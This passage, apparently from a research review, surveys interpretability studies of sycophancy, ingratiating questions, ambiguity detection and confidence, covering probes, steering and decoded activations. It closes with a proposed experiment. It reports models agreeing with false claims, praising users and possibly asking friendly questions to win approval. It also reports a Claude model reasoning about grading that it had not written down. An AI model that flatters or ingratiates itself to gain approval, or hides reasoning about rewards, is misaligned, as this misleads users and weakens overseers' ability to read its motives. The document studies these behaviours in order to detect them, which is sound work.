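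The probe for sycophantic agreement might have detected only that the user's claim was false. But steering models by adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made them agree with false claims more often, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. The table gives the average effect of steering across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
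|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation held when the researchers removed the other behaviours' directions before steering. It also held in longer conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief. In those conversations, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in sooner but produced no extra praise. However, none of the realistic tests was designed to draw out praise, so the evidence about praise comes mainly from artificial examples.

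If agreement and praise have separate directions in a model's activations, ingratiating questions may well have another. A developer could then remove flattery from the model without changing its ingratiating questions, and a probe for flattery might not detect those questions.

A direction that makes a model praise people doesn't explain why it normally praises them. Similarly, if researchers derived a direction by comparing replies with and without friendly questions, adding it to the model's activations would probably produce more of those questions, whatever the model's usual reason for asking. To study why the model asks, they need directions for the possible causes, derived from texts that contain no questions.

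### What models infer about the user

A model may ask a question because of what it infers about the user. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, had models describe what users probably had in mind. For messages about personal problems and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in these descriptions. The models also scored each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, including that the user wanted emotional support, wanted information or was right.

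The researchers then trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models. On the larger, 70-billion-parameter model, the probes ranked a high-scoring message above a low-scoring one 81% to 85% of the time on average. Steering towards the assumption that the user wanted validation or support generally made replies more validating, and steering towards the assumption that they wanted information or practical help made replies less validating.

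The researchers expected steering towards the assumption that the user wanted objectivity to reduce every kind of sycophancy. It made replies vaguer instead, so the name of a steering direction is only a hypothesis about its effects.

Some of the probes used Llama's activations to predict scores that GPT-4o or Gemini had assigned, so they may have picked up emotional wording that would lead any model to the same score. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may capture such language. As a check, they took 300 messages and added a sentence telling the model to assume that the user was, or was not, seeking emotional support. They did the same for the other assumptions. Nearly all the probes' scores moved in the expected direction. The topic of the message therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but a probe could still be responding to the words of the added sentence.

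These results suggest another explanation for friendly questions. A model might ask about the trip because its activations represent the traveller as someone who wants company. The question would then depend on an assumption about what the traveller wants, and might not depend on the goodwill it earns.

A model's assumptions about what users want may often be wrong. Cheng and colleagues showed people messages that implicitly sought reassurance. When the message went to another person, 94% thought it called for reassurance or emotional support, but only 58% expected this when they imagined sending it to an AI. The models' scores reflected the expectations people have of each other, which is consistent with the models having learned their assumptions from human conversations.

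### Signs that a request is incomplete

Researchers have also looked for internal signs that a request is ambiguous. For *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes distinguished ambiguous from clear questions with 91% to 97% accuracy, and probes that read only one to three activations did nearly as well. When the researchers steered all the activations at a layer, the models stopped directly answering 54% to 93% of the ambiguous questions they had previously answered. The steering figures combine refusals with clarifying questions, so they don't show how often the models asked.

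*Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) also found that probes could detect ambiguity, sometimes with more than 90% accuracy, where direct prompting was unreliable. Models also made many mistakes when Su and Cardie asked them about ambiguity. One could conclude that models' internal states represent far more ambiguity than their answers indicate.

The comparison with Su and Cardie is unfair, though. Both studies used AmbigQA, but Su and Cardie's clear questions were originally clear, while Zhang, Duan and colleagues used rewritten versions of the ambiguous ones. For example, the clear version of a question about the "All-Star game 2018" mentions the "NBA All-Star game in 2018". A probe could do well on such pairs just by detecting longer or more specific questions. In one model, accuracy passed 90% at the second layer, early enough to make this shortcut plausible. The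 probes did classify 89% to 98% of 1,000 mostly clear trivia questions correctly, but trivia questions are often long and specific too.

*FinInteract* (2026) reports that four open Qwen models show internal signs when a finance request is ambiguous. It compares a bare question with the same question followed by the missing context, so length could affect this result too. But the signal emerged towards the final layers, so the two studies may have detected different things. In versions of the models without instruction training, a probe could also identify the type of ambiguity. If that result is sound, learning to predict text is enough to give a model some of the information it would need to ask sensibly.

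Researchers can test how much a probe's accuracy depends on surface features by training a second classifier on those features alone. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) did this with the words and lengths of questions and answers. If a probe for incomplete requests is no more accurate than such a classifier, its accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything beyond surface features.

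*AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about pictures, comes closest to steering a model's questions. A typical request is "What is the man holding?" for a picture of several men. For each of three models with about 8 billion parameters, the study computed a direction in the model's internal states from replies that asked which man the user meant and replies that simply picked one. This direction separated the two kinds of reply almost perfectly, but adding it to the internal states produced clarifying questions in fewer than 20% of ambiguous cases. With one Qwen model, steering alone produced questions in 3% of cases, an instruction to ask when unsure produced them in 44%, and the two together produced them in 92%.

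Reading a direction accurately therefore doesn't guarantee control over behaviour. Averaged over this task and another in which models had to answer for every person the user might mean, the combination produced the intended behaviour in 86% of ambiguous cases, but also in 66% of clear ones, where it was unnecessary. Using a separate ambiguity probe to decide whether to encourage or suppress the behaviour changed these figures to 74% and 17%.

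The last result shows that a probe can help a system ask at better times, but not that the models check for ambiguity themselves. The researchers trained the ambiguity probe on one model's activations and used it to control all three models.

### Confidence and known answers

The best evidence that a model acts on an internal sign of what it lacks comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a study of when models decline to answer. The researchers first gave models multiple-choice questions with no option to decline and measured their confidence in each answer. They then repeated the questions with that option added. When GPT-4o's earlier confidence was 0.1 higher, it was about 12 percentage points less likely to decline. Knowing the question's difficulty as well did little to improve predictions of whether it would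 decline.

They then steered Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, on 500 questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of them when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence between declining and the real answers, and about a quarter from a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

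This two-stage method, which first predicts a choice and then steers it, would suit a study of clarifying questions, but the direction would need to be built differently. Kumaran and colleagues built theirs by comparing cases where the best answer was well ahead of the option to decline with cases where it was only slightly ahead. Their direction may therefore include a tendency against declining as well as confidence in the answer. A direction for needing information would be more convincing if it came from texts that gave the model no occasion to ask a question.

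A model's internal states can show signs of confidence before it writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other factual questions, and their scores closely tracked models' "I don't know" replies.

Researchers could adapt a probe trained on trivia to test whether a chatbot already has the answer to a question it asks a user. If a user has written "I can't wait to go", researchers could give the model that message and ask it whether the user is looking forward to the trip. A high probe score would suggest that the model already has the answer, so asking the user would add little information. But the probe may not work for facts about a user, so researchers would first need to test it on those.

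Asking a question might also help a model before anyone replies. In Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), *What Am I Missing?*, one copy of a model paused while solving a mathematics problem and asked another copy a question. A probe of the activations before and after the question predicted fairly well whether the final answer would be right, even without the reply. The researchers suggest that writing the question brings out what is uncertain in the model's working.

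If so, a question could fail the answer-swap test and still have helped the model reason. The practical benefit was doubtful, though, because the exchanges were as likely to make correct solutions wrong as to correct wrong ones. A model could also ask such questions in its private reasoning, without involving the user.

### Written reasoning and decoded activations

Many models write out some reasoning before they reply, and researchers can search it for motives. If a model wrote "A friendly question will get a better rating" and then asked one, that would be a useful lead. But Hase and Potts found that written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. A plausible explanation that the model needed more information may therefore be false, and reasoning that doesn't mention ratings proves little about whether they influenced the question.

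Several newer tools try to describe activations directly in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer questions about the activations of models such as Llama 3.3 and Claude Haiku 3.5. A researcher could give such an oracle the activations from just before a model asks a friendly question, then ask, "Does the model expect this user to like the reply?"

If an activation oracle were asked why a model posed a clarifying question, its answer would need checking. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too vague to verify. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots in which the activations contain a concept but the oracle doesn't mention it. The activations may therefore contain the concept of approval even if the oracle's answer leaves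 it out.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no labelled examples. One model turns an activation into text, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

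The method helped researchers at Anthropic find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The decoded texts suggested that the model assumed the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but not the reply. A similar search might reveal what a model assumes about a user just before it asks a friendly question.

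Two of their other findings bear more directly on approval, though neither concerned questions to users. In a check of another Claude model before its release, the decoded texts revealed reasoning about grading that the model had not written down. In a simple experiment, the researchers edited a decoded text, converted the edit into a steering direction, and used that direction to change which responses Claude Opus 4.6 treated as likely to earn a reward. An activation may thus contain information about expected rewards that researchers can read and alter.

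The decoded texts can also invent details, such as a king who wasn't in the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and test them by other means. Even an accurate text may not identify a cause. According to jaisood's newsletter post *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, such texts can mention an influence without indicating whether it changed the outcome. They are most useful for suggesting directions for steering experiments.

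### A proposed experiment

A proposed experiment, which nobody appears to have run, would vary whether the model needs more information and, separately, whether it stands to gain from being liked. All the requests would be worded as instructions.

| | Liking doesn't affect the model's score | Liking affects the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Detail missing | A traveller wants the next train to Springfield. An accuracy check decides the score. | A traveller wants the next train to Springfield. The traveller's liking for the model decides the score. |
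| Nothing missing | A traveller wants the next train to Chicago. An accuracy check decides the score. | A traveller wants the next train to Chicago. The traveller's liking for the model decides the score. |

The researchers would use hundreds of such requests on many subjects, with complete and incomplete versions of equal length. They would choose a model that asks both needed and friendly questions fairly often, because if only 1% of its replies contained friendly questions, there would be little room for steering to reduce them.

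Before running these conversations, the researchers would train two probes on other texts that contain no questions. They would train the first, meant to detect whether a request needs clarification, on pairs such as "Set an alarm for seven tomorrow morning" and "Set an alarm for sometime tomorrow morning". They would train the second, for expected approval, on descriptions of assistants whose scores depend on being liked and assistants whose scores depend on something else. Neither set of texts would mention trains. The researchers would then test both probes on new subjects and wordings, comparing them with a classifier that uses only words and length.

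The approval probe is meant to detect when a model will gain from being liked, but it might instead detect when a user wants company. Its training texts should therefore include lonely users whose opinions don't affect any score, and brisk users whose opinions do. A third probe, for when the model assumes the user wants support, would help separate the two.

In the main conversations, the researchers would read the activations just before the model begins its reply, so that a probe couldn't respond to the wording or punctuation of the model's own question. For each kind of question, they would then fit

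$$\log\frac{P(\text{ask})}{1-P(\text{ask})} = \beta_0 + \beta_N N + \beta_A A + \text{controls},$$

where $N$ is the score for need and $A$ the score for expected approval. The controls would cover the subject, the length and which of the four versions of the request the model received. Without the last of these, the approval score might predict friendly questions only because it reflected the sentence about scoring. With it, the test is whether the model asks more often when the score is higher among requests with the same instructions.

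Next, the researchers would strengthen and weaken each direction and count both kinds of question, since the possible explanations predict different results. They would repeat this with random directions of equal strength, because any disturbance might change how often a model asks questions.

| Explanation | Score that predicts asking | Steering need | Steering expected approval |
|---|---|---|---|
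| A genuine request for information | Need | Changes how often the model asks | Little effect |
| Ingratiation | Expected approval | Little effect | Changes how often the model asks |
| A question that both informs and pleases | Both | Changes how often the model asks | Changes how often the model asks |
| An attempt to suit a user who seems to want support | The third probe's score | Little effect | Little effect |
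| Habit | Neither | Little effect | Little effect |

A model may well ask "Which Springfield?" and "Are you looking forward to the trip?" for different reasons. If lowering the model's expectation of approval cut the friendly question from 30% of replies to 10% but left the needed one at 60%, only the friendly question would look ingratiating. If both fell by the same proportion, the model might just have become less talkative, so researchers should also measure the length of its replies and how often it makes friendly remarks that aren't questions.

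A result suggesting that the model asks out of habit would be the hardest to trust, because a poor probe would produce it too. The researchers would therefore need to show that each direction affects the model's output. Steering along the need direction should change the model's answer when they ask it whether a request is complete, and steering along the expected-approval direction should change its prediction of the score it will get. If steering has both effects but doesn't change the friendly questions, habit becomes more credible.

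Even then, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment on a copy of the model from before preference training to learn whether the habit came from text the model copied or from raters who liked such questions. If it came from the raters, the questions would still be ingratiating.

If steering changes the friendly questions, the researchers should also test removing the approval direction on its own. A matching drop in those questions would be better evidence than steering alone that the model normally relies on the direction. If removing it had no effect, steering might have worked by an unusual route, or the model might hold the same information elsewhere.

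The researchers would need about 1,250 replies in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25%. Testing four versions of the requests in six settings (no steering, a random direction, and each of the two main directions up and down) would take 30,000 replies, which is feasible for a small open model.

Results from one small model might not apply to a leading chatbot. In experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, the same method changed praise by 39 points in a Llama model but by only 4 in a somewhat smaller Qwen model. Outside researchers can repeat the experiment on larger open models, but not on closed ones, because they can't access the activations. The developers of closed models would have to run it themselves, as Anthropic did when it decoded and steered the activations of Claude Opus 4.6.
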